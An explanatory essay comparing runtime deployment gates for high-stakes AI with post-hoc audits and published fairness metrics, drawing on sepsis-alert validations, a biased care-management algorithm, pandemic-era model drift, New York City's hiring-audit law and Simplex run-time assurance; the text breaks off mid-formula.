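# Runtime Deployment Gates for High-Stakes AI, Compared with Audits and Published Fairness Metrics

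## What a runtime gate is and how it differs from an audit and a fairness report

A runtime deployment gate changes what an AI system in use may do when a live measurement of that system crosses a set limit. The change can range from requiring a person to approve each output to suspending the system and having something else do its work. Gates matter most for high-stakes systems, whose mistakes can damage people's health or deprive them of liberty or income. Such a system can get worse after release without anyone altering it, because the patients, customers, staff and data feeds around it change.

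Organisations have two older ways of checking these systems. A post-hoc audit examines a system's past decisions after they have taken effect. A static fairness report is a set of published figures on how a system treats different groups, computed once or at long intervals on a fixed dataset. Both can contain very good information, but neither changes how the system behaves unless somebody reads it and acts.

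### The running case: a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, so many American hospitals run software meant to detect it. One widely used program is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, from the health-records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

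Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, checked the model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, counting a score of 25 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. Their results supply the basic measures:

- The false negative rate is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model missed. It was 38%: in those cases the score did not reach 25 in the eight hours before sepsis began.
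- The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert anyway. It was 12.4%.
- The selection rate is the share of all patients the model flagged, rightly or wrongly. It works out at about 14%.

A false positive rate of 12.4% produced six false alerts for every true one because so few patients have sepsis.

An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in either the false positive rate or the false negative rate. The false positive rate was 32.2% among patients over 69 and 0.8% among those under 34, a gap of about 31 points. The false negative rates differed by a similar amount in the opposite direction: the model missed 33% of sepsis cases in the older group and 65% in the younger (a rough figure, since the younger group had only 54 cases). Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, yet at this setting the false positive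 rate was 15.3% for white patients and 6.0% for Black patients. Measuring these gaps does not determine which of them are unfair.

All of these rates also depend on the unit of counting. Tuttle and colleagues repeated the analysis prediction by prediction, checking each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. With the same patients and model, there were now 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The AUC is roughly the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Anyone building a gate has to choose the unit of counting before setting a limit, or the limit will have no clear meaning.

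### The same model under a report, an audit and a gate

If a hospital published the Boston table of error rates by age, sex and race on its website, it would have a static fairness report. The table covers eleven weeks of 2024 at one setting of the alert. It will stay accurate for that period, but the alert will keep firing even if its error rates change afterwards.

American rules have required a related disclosure that covers more than fairness. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, from January 2025, certified health-record software with a sepsis alert or similar tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, and how well it performed at validation. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency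 requirement for predictive AI in certified records. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label, which is apt because a nutrition label describes a product as it left the factory. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported in October that ONC, the federal office that runs the certification scheme, had eliminated the cards in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of which takes effect 60 days after its scheduled publication on October 28.

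Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) audited the same model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores with patient outcomes in 227,091 encounters at four health systems where the alert was live, and included what they call a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the site, many false alerts at every site, and no group for which the model did strikingly better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would predict. The audit is much more informative than a label, but it came late, more than eleven months after its last patient data and two and a half years after its first. It led to advice to hospitals, chiefly to validate the model locally and manage the alert burden.

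Now suppose a hospital puts a gate on the model. Each night, software recalculates the false negative rate, which started at 38%, over the most recent confirmed sepsis cases. If the rate passes 48% (an invented number), the hospital's system switches that night to a fallback. From the next patient on, a nurse screens every patient with a fixed bedside score, whatever the model's output.

### The five parts of a gate

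A gate of this sort is a loop, and each of its parts can be done badly.

1. Measurement. Something has to produce a number from live use. Here it is the false negative rate over recent cases.
2. Trigger limit. This is the value of the monitored metric at which the gate acts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting degradation, gives the usual form: $m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_{val}) - \delta_m$. In words, performance $m$ of model $f$ on current data $D_t$ has fallen below its performance on the validation data by more than a margin $\delta_m$ chosen beforehand. (For an error rate, where higher is worse, the inequality flips.) When true outcomes are missing, the review substitutes a comparison of the model's current outputs with its earlier ones, and flags a shift when the distance between them exceeds a limit.
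3. Decision rule. The rule fixes what follows from a crossing: whether one bad night is enough, whether software or a named person decides, and how long that person has.
4. Change of deployment state. The deployment state is the permission the system currently has, such as full use, restricted use, human review of every case, or suspended.
5. Route back. Somebody has to specify in advance what evidence restores the earlier permission. Without this part the hospital has a kill switch.

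*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for AI agents that arrange hospital discharges and referrals. At level 0 the agent only drafts actions, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the agent may complete defined low-risk administrative tasks alone. When live measurements worsen, a "circuit breaker" automatically lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. Failed deliveries count immediately, while slower signals such as drift go through a CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a change, so that one odd day does not trip the breaker. Updated rules must pass tests and a silent trial period before the agent gets more freedom. The system is so far a proof of concept on stored records, with no results from live care.

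Closing the gate helps only if the fallback, whatever does the work while the gate is closed, is good enough. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, an obvious fallback would be the first version of the sepsis model, which kept running silently in the background. Because it did worse than the new version at every site and every alert setting, switching to it would help only after the new version had deteriorated a good deal. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that switching off an AI "judge", a model that checks the output of other models, may remove a safeguard if the judge blocks unsafe outputs. It recommends verifying the fallback before release.

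### Monitoring, gating and release tests

A gate changes what the system is permitted to do, whereas monitoring only notifies someone. If the system would keep running as before when everyone ignored the signal, the hospital has monitoring rather than a gate. A gate can still involve a person. For example, a physician might have to decide within a day, with the system suspended by default if no decision comes.

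Much of the AI oversight that hospitals have, or have been advised to have, is monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a careful version in which senior clinicians and safety teams review alert rates, staff overrides and incident reports every week or month, with extra reviews after an incident or a sudden shift. In a survey reported by ONC, 79% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use, and 58% said they did so for all or most of their models. A hospital could truthfully say it monitors its models without having any rule that switches one off. Monitoring plans from manufacturers are much less common. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the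 US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Practitioners seem least sure how to act on a signal. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, collected views from about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it "unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

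Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) formalize the same distinction in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They note that researchers have traditionally evaluated fairness once, over a fixed dataset, and instead treat it as something that changes while a system runs. Their monitor is a function that takes the sequence of outcomes so far and returns an interval likely to contain the true value of the fairness measure. Their enforcer takes the same sequence but can also overwrite outcomes to keep the measure within a target range, so unlike the monitor, it can affect the person whose case comes next.

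A test before release controls permission because a system that fails it does not go live. Boston had a good setting for such a test, since the sepsis model was scoring real patients without clinicians seeing the scores. But a release test ends when the system passes. Rao and colleagues point out that such evaluations mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A runtime gate repeatedly tests the current version of the system on the cases it is now receiving.

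### Labels and drift

To know that the sepsis model missed someone, the hospital needs the label, which is the confirmed outcome of the case. Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. For sepsis this delay is fairly short, because the hospital can usually determine the label from the patient's chart within days. Wong and colleagues counted a case when the record showed a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a worsening organ-function score within set windows of hours or days. In other fields labels can take months, and Rao and colleagues list late, costly or missing labels among the main barriers to monitoring.

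A label that arrives quickly can still be misleading. The sepsis definition depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though sepsis rates at their sites held steady after the switch to the new version. The count also omits patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

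Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the outcomes or in the relation between them. A hospital that opens a maternity wing will see its inputs drift, perhaps harmlessly. If the same blood pressure and temperature come to carry a different risk of sepsis, the relation itself has moved, and the model will probably get worse. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, give an example from retail in which a model that predicts lost customers suddenly receives fewer page visits from young users. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a rival's sale, or a broken data feed. The right response is then to wait, to retrain the model or to repair the feed, and the drift statistic alone cannot settle which. A gate that closes on drift alone will therefore produce some false alarms, meaning triggers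 when the system has not become worse. (A false alarm is an error by the gate. A false alert about a patient is an error by the model.)

### Two things called "threshold"

The literature uses "threshold" for two different numbers. The decision cut-off is the score above which the AI system gives a positive result, raises an alert or reports a match for an individual patient. In Boston it was 25. The trigger limit is the value at which a monitored metric, computed over many patients, causes the gate to act, such as the 48% in the invented example above.

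The two meanings of "threshold" are easy to confuse. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops who asked for "deviation thresholds" meant trigger limits. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026), a proposal for governing deployment states, measures how sensitive fairness results are to the "threshold", meaning the cut-off. Wu and colleagues use the word both for the confidence a single inference must reach and for limits on drift.

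The mix-up matters in practice because changing the cut-off changes the metrics. If a hospital raises its cut-off from 25 to 35 to reduce alerts, it will also miss more cases, and a gate that monitors either number could close even though the model hasn't changed. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, with false positive rates of 17% and 6%. A trigger limit of 10% false positives would have closed the gate in Michigan on the first day, while Emory's rate would have been well below the limit. Any record of a trigger limit should therefore include the cut-off in use when the limit was set.

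### What delay costs

The speed of the response matters because errors accumulate. For example, if a system makes 20 decisions a day and its error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, it makes an average of one extra error a day until somebody or something intervenes.

With a yearly audit, a failure that starts at a random moment goes undetected for half a year on average, causing about 183 extra errors. If a gate needs about 150 confirmed outcomes to detect a change of this size (the derivation belongs with the choice of trigger limit), it collects them in seven and a half days at 20 a day, after about 8 extra errors. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, the gate acts after about 38 extra errors.

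In general, the extra errors before the gate acts come to $\Delta(m + nL)$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in the error rate, $m$ the number of labels needed, $n$ the decisions per day and $L$ the label delay in days. Here that is 0.05 × (150 + 600), or 37.5. Traffic affects only the second term, so label delay dominates in a busy system:

| Arrangement | Extra errors at 20 decisions a day | Extra errors at 2,000 decisions a day |
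|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (average) | about 183 | about 18,250 |
| Gate, immediate labels | about 8 | about 8 |
| Gate, labels after 30 days | about 38 | about 3,000 |
| Dashboard nobody must act on | no upper bound | no upper bound |

A dashboard may show the jump within a week, and an attentive team may fix it the same afternoon. But nothing requires them to, so we can't put a number in that row.

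The audit row is optimistic because it assumes that the auditors finish and the hospital responds on the day of the audit. A hospital that waited for a study that took as long to publish as Wong and colleagues' would add another 350 or so errors at the lower volume. The gate rows are also optimistic because they assume that every case gets a label and that closing the gate brings the error rate back to 5%. If the fallback gets 12% of cases wrong, closing the gate adds errors, however quickly it closes.

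## What audits and published fairness metrics catch and what they miss

Audits are slow, but they have uncovered some of the most serious known faults in deployed prediction systems, including some that a runtime gate would probably have missed. An auditor can ask whether a system predicts the right thing, while a gate only compares one number with one limit, both chosen beforehand.

### A wrong target that looked healthy

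The best-known case concerns software that American health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusually good access to the product's inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

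Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

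The manufacturer built the product to predict next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. It did not use race as an input, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions ranked Black patients too low. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes this as a well-known case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters.

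Suppose the hospital had put a gate on this product, set to close if Black and white patients with the same score differed in actual cost by more than 10% (an invented limit). At the median score, the costs were $5,147 and $4,995, a difference of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%. The gate would have stayed open indefinitely, and a static fairness report with the same figures would have been reassuring. A gate that compares current performance with validation performance would also have failed, because the fault was there from the first day and nothing had got worse.

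Human review did not help much either. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 29.2% if patients had been ranked by predicted chronic conditions. When a gate falls back on human review of every case, reviewers who start from the model's score may repeat its error.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested a remedy, which a gate can't do, by training new models on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with a highest-risk group that accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772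 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%.

That audit went about as well as an audit can, but the patient data came from 2013 to 2015, the results appeared in October 2019, and the manufacturer cooperated voluntarily. Once an audit identifies the right measurement, a hospital can build a gate on it, for example by tracking chronic conditions by race at each score. But it's hard to see how anyone would have chosen that metric before somebody suspected a problem with the target.

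### Repeated audits of one sepsis alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had paused the alerts for a time in 2020, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, then checked it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The main results, with those for version 2, are as follows:

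| Validation | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, within six hours of the alert | 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| The same alerts, over the whole stay | 1 | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 60% (fixed by design) | 7–14% |
| The same four systems | 2 | 60% (fixed by design) | 13–26% |
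| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The two Houston rows describe the same alerts, but the model's apparent quality triples or quadruples with the longer window. A vendor, a critic and a gate designer could each choose a different row and still report the results accurately.

Version 1 also had a timing problem, because an alert has little value after the doctor has acted. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which the model's reported success rate was 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicions rather than the physiology of sepsis. One likely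 reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

A gate that scored accuracy over the whole stay would have recorded the inflated 87%. The auditors found the fault by changing when they scored the predictions. Wong and colleagues applied a similar test to version 2, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four sites, so version 2 seems to have largely avoided this problem.

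A gate with an absolute limit could have caught version 1. If a hospital had required at least 15% of alerts to be correct, counted over six hours, the gate would have closed almost at once at the Houston figure of 7.6%. A gate triggered by deterioration from the hospital's own starting level would have stayed open, because that level was already poor.

After the audits, Epic released version 2 in 2022, and Wong and colleagues credit it with addressing earlier methodological concerns. But Houston's county health system switched on version 1 in December 2022, the year after the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Nobody had to act on the published finding, so it gave these organisations' patients no protection.

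Even a very large audit covers only part of what a hospital needs to know. The four-system study of version 2 left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score then. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those cases as missed, the share caught there falls from 60% to about 42%.

The results also depend on how each hospital sets up the product. All four systems had tuned version 2 to their own patients, whereas the Boston hospitals tested the untuned version. One audit's advice can also conflict with another's findings. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false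 alerts suppressed later useful ones. A hospital that silences repeat alerts should test the effect on its own patients.

### Models that decayed during the pandemic

Gates are designed for models that start well and get worse, such as the University of Pennsylvania Health System's algorithm for estimating the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019, a score of 10% or more has prompted the oncologist to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes for future care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within 180 days, compared with 42.3% from June to December 2020.

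The share of deaths the algorithm anticipated fell by 16.5 percentage points, but Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a report by KFF Health News, described it as 7 points worse at predicting who would die. The drop of about 7 points was in the share of appointments flagged as high-risk, which went from 35.0% to 28.2%. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one.

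The likely cause was a change in how patients used the hospital. Overall mortality stayed about the same, but video appointments rose from almost none to 26%, and the share of appointments with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without tests and 14.0% for those with them. Some untested patients were no doubt healthier, but others probably had no tests just because they stayed at home.

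Whether a gate would have caught the decay depends on its metric:

- AUC or calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) would probably have missed it. According to the published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), neither declined markedly. If many scores fall together, the ranking that AUC measures can survive while far fewer patients reach a fixed cut-off of 10%.
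- The false negative rate would have jumped from about 41% to 58%. But labels take up to 180 days, so the complete set for patients seen at the start of June would have arrived in late November, when the scores were already returning to normal.
- The share of appointments flagged needs no labels, so a gate on it could have closed within weeks. It could not have distinguished a worse algorithm from healthier patients.

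The audit did make that distinction, in a preprint dated March 2022, almost two years after the decay began.

A second pandemic-era audit shows why a fall in a metric needs interpretation. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans. The share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, while accuracy and AUC held steady. Kolla and colleagues estimate 18,288 additional false positives and recommend regular audits together with real-time alerts.

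However, most of that fall doesn't seem to come from the model getting worse at identifying high-risk veterans. The analysis always flagged the riskiest 10% of veterans, while the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model caught about 48% of these outcomes in both years. Even if it had caught the same share at the end as at the start, the proportion of correct flags would have dropped to about 14.4%. A gate on that proportion would have closed mainly because fewer veterans went to hospital. The model did get somewhat worse, since its predicted risks no longer matched outcomes among the highest-scoring veterans. Separating the two effects required analysing several metrics together.

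Few hospitals can audit their models routinely. KFF Health News reported that auditing just two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. That amount of work is manageable, but the delay is a bigger problem because a model's performance can decline and recover in that time.

### What a model card contains

Static reports take less effort to use than audits because the reader only has to look up a figure. The standard format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It lists who built the model, which uses it is and isn't suited to, and its training and test data. It gives the performance measures and decision cut-offs, with results for separate groups and combinations of groups, such as older women. It also covers ethical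 considerations and known limits.

A good model card can prevent harm before a system goes live. For example, a hospital that treats many children can reject a model that its developer tested only on adults. But the developer has to supply that information, and many don't. Mirugwe cites a review which found that developers disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data for fewer than 30% of authorised AI medical devices.

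The figures on a card also describe performance under test conditions, which may differ greatly from those where the system is used. Mirugwe gives the example of an algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease that caught 87% of cases in validation. In public clinics in northern India, it caught between 60% and 80%, and at worst it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy patients, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images. The validation figure was a poor guide to performance in those clinics from the first day of use.

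Updating the card every year would help with gradual change but might come too late for early failures. Mirugwe reports 182 recalls of AI-enabled devices in the United States, 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

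The central figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the median. Employers publish the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

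The ratio uses only selection rates, so it doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose ratio is 0.5 complies by publishing it and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A gate would set a limit for the same ratio and a consequence for crossing it.

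Few employers have published anything. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing has no such tool or has one and didn't disclose it. Employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published ratios may well be better than those of the typical tool.

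The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people.

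### When public audits change companies

Public embarrassment can sometimes lead companies to fix errors when the law does not. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. It named the companies and reported error rates for darker-skinned women of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for the Chinese company Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three had released new versions, and the rates had dropped to 1.5%, 4.1% and 17.0%.

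"Actionable Auditing" also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Both error rates were higher than those of the named companies, which suggests that being named mattered. But Amazon and Kairos had not been measured before, so we don't know how much they had improved on their own. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so better scores on it may not mean equal improvement elsewhere. Later work, including tests of the face recognition that British police use, has examined a different task, matching one face to another.

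Amazon disputed the findings at first. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general-purpose face recognition business, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. Amazon later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. The audits had provided the evidence, but the protests probably explain why IBM and Amazon acted when they did, more than two years after the first error rates came out.

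## Gates that check each output before it takes effect

Even a fast audit examines decisions that have already affected somebody. A gate can act after a system produces an output but before that output takes effect, so it can hold back one bad output and let the rest through. Engineers have long built gates like this for aircraft and robots. For some machines, they can prove that the gate keeps the machine safe, but the proof relies on conditions that decisions about people rarely meet.

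### The Simplex architecture

An output is easiest to check when a program can test whether it is right. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified program stops it from adding or deleting items and checks that the finished list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, however many bugs the fast program has.

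Nobody can check a steering command this way, because the command alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. But engineers can often calculate the state in which it would leave the machine, and whether a simple controller could still rescue the machine from there. The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed, relies on this calculation. It has four parts:

1. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, proposes each command. It does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe.
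2. A safe controller stands by. It is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do.
3. A monitor reads the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and predicts the next state if the proposed command goes through.
4. Switching logic passes the command on if the safe controller could still recover from the predicted state. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

The safe controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can recover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calculates this region for a small simulated rover that must stay at least 20 cm from any obstacle. The safe controller starts by braking. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is 20 cm at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Adding the 20 cm margin and 1 cm for gaps between the sensors gives a minimum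 distance of 41 cm at top speed and 26 cm at half speed. Ten times a second, the monitor simulates the network's next command, and the safe controller takes over if that command would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than the minimum distance for its speed.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. If it checked only whether the rover was already within 20 cm of an obstacle, it would leave the network in control at 30 cm and full speed, when the rover could no longer stop in time to keep its margin. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken a rule against hitting walls but can no longer stop in time.

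Switching too early is also a problem. Engineers can seldom calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable, and the safe controller takes over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary takeovers by preparing several safe controllers and calculating the usable region for current conditions while the robot runs. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

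Real aircraft use the same idea. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within limits that the simpler one can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16s that takes over from the human pilot to prevent a collision with the ground.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, once the safe controller took over, it kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. This is safe, but a rover that has braked makes no progress toward its target until someone does so.

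Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for returning control to the network, and made it stricter than the rule for taking control away. Their rover switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, about twice the distance at which the brakes take over at top speed. Without this gap, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

While the safe controller drives, the network continues to output commands, which are not executed. The software retrains the network on these commands, with a heavy penalty for any that would have led out of the recoverable region. The safe controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles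 were in the same places in every run, so the improvement may be smaller with a different layout.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied a similar rule to a physical pendulum balancing upright. Their monitor computes an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the proven region. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back when it falls below 0.1. They skipped the prediction of the next state because computing time was tight, and relied on the proven region being smaller than the true one. Skipping the prediction never caused a failure in their experiments, but it weakens the guarantee.

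### Checking the rescue plan while the machine runs

Proving in advance that the backup controller is safe is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. At every step, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands. The sequence starts with the high-performance controller's proposed command and ends with the system in a state it can safely stay in forever, such as a car parked at the roadside.

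A decision module simulates the proposed sequence of commands. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. The machine starts with a safe sequence, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. This holds only if the decision module is trustworthy and the model of how the machine moves is accurate.

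Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup controller used collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they forced large detours that kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. With the decision module, the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet and stayed closer to their intended routes.

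### Why decisions about people are different

Both versions of Simplex need a model that predicts what follows from an output, and a fallback that can recover from the result. Some medical devices nearly meet both requirements. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be taken back once it has been delivered, so the safe controller turns off the pump. It has to take over while it can still keep the patient's blood sugar from falling too low, and that deadline can be calculated from equations for blood sugar.

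No comparable equations describe what happens to a patient after a sepsis alert, or to a family after a welfare office rejects its claim. A fallback such as a nurse using a bedside score will also miss some cases of sepsis, and nobody can prove a limit on how many. A rover can stop without harming anyone, but if a hospital or welfare office stops acting, a patient may die untreated or a claimant may lose their home.

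*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still places Simplex at the centre of its plan for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, and requires a verified safe controller. It cautions that a limit estimated from tests is only empirical evidence and that an uncertainty score does not guarantee safety. A gate on decisions about people usually has only limits and scores of this kind.

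A runtime gate can't check whether a prediction is right, because that requires the label, which is not yet available. It has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusual input, low confidence, incomplete records or disagreement with other models. A gate that uses these signs can hold back a correct output or miss a wrong one, so its value has to be measured. Some fairness methods also alter individual decisions at this point, but they aim for balance between groups.

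### A gate on fraud predictions

Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, made such a measurement on predictions of credit-card fraud. The gate sits between the model and whoever receives its output, and computes a score for each prediction:

$$G = w_I g_I + w_F g_F + w_V g_V$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1, and each factor $g$ runs from 0 to 1:

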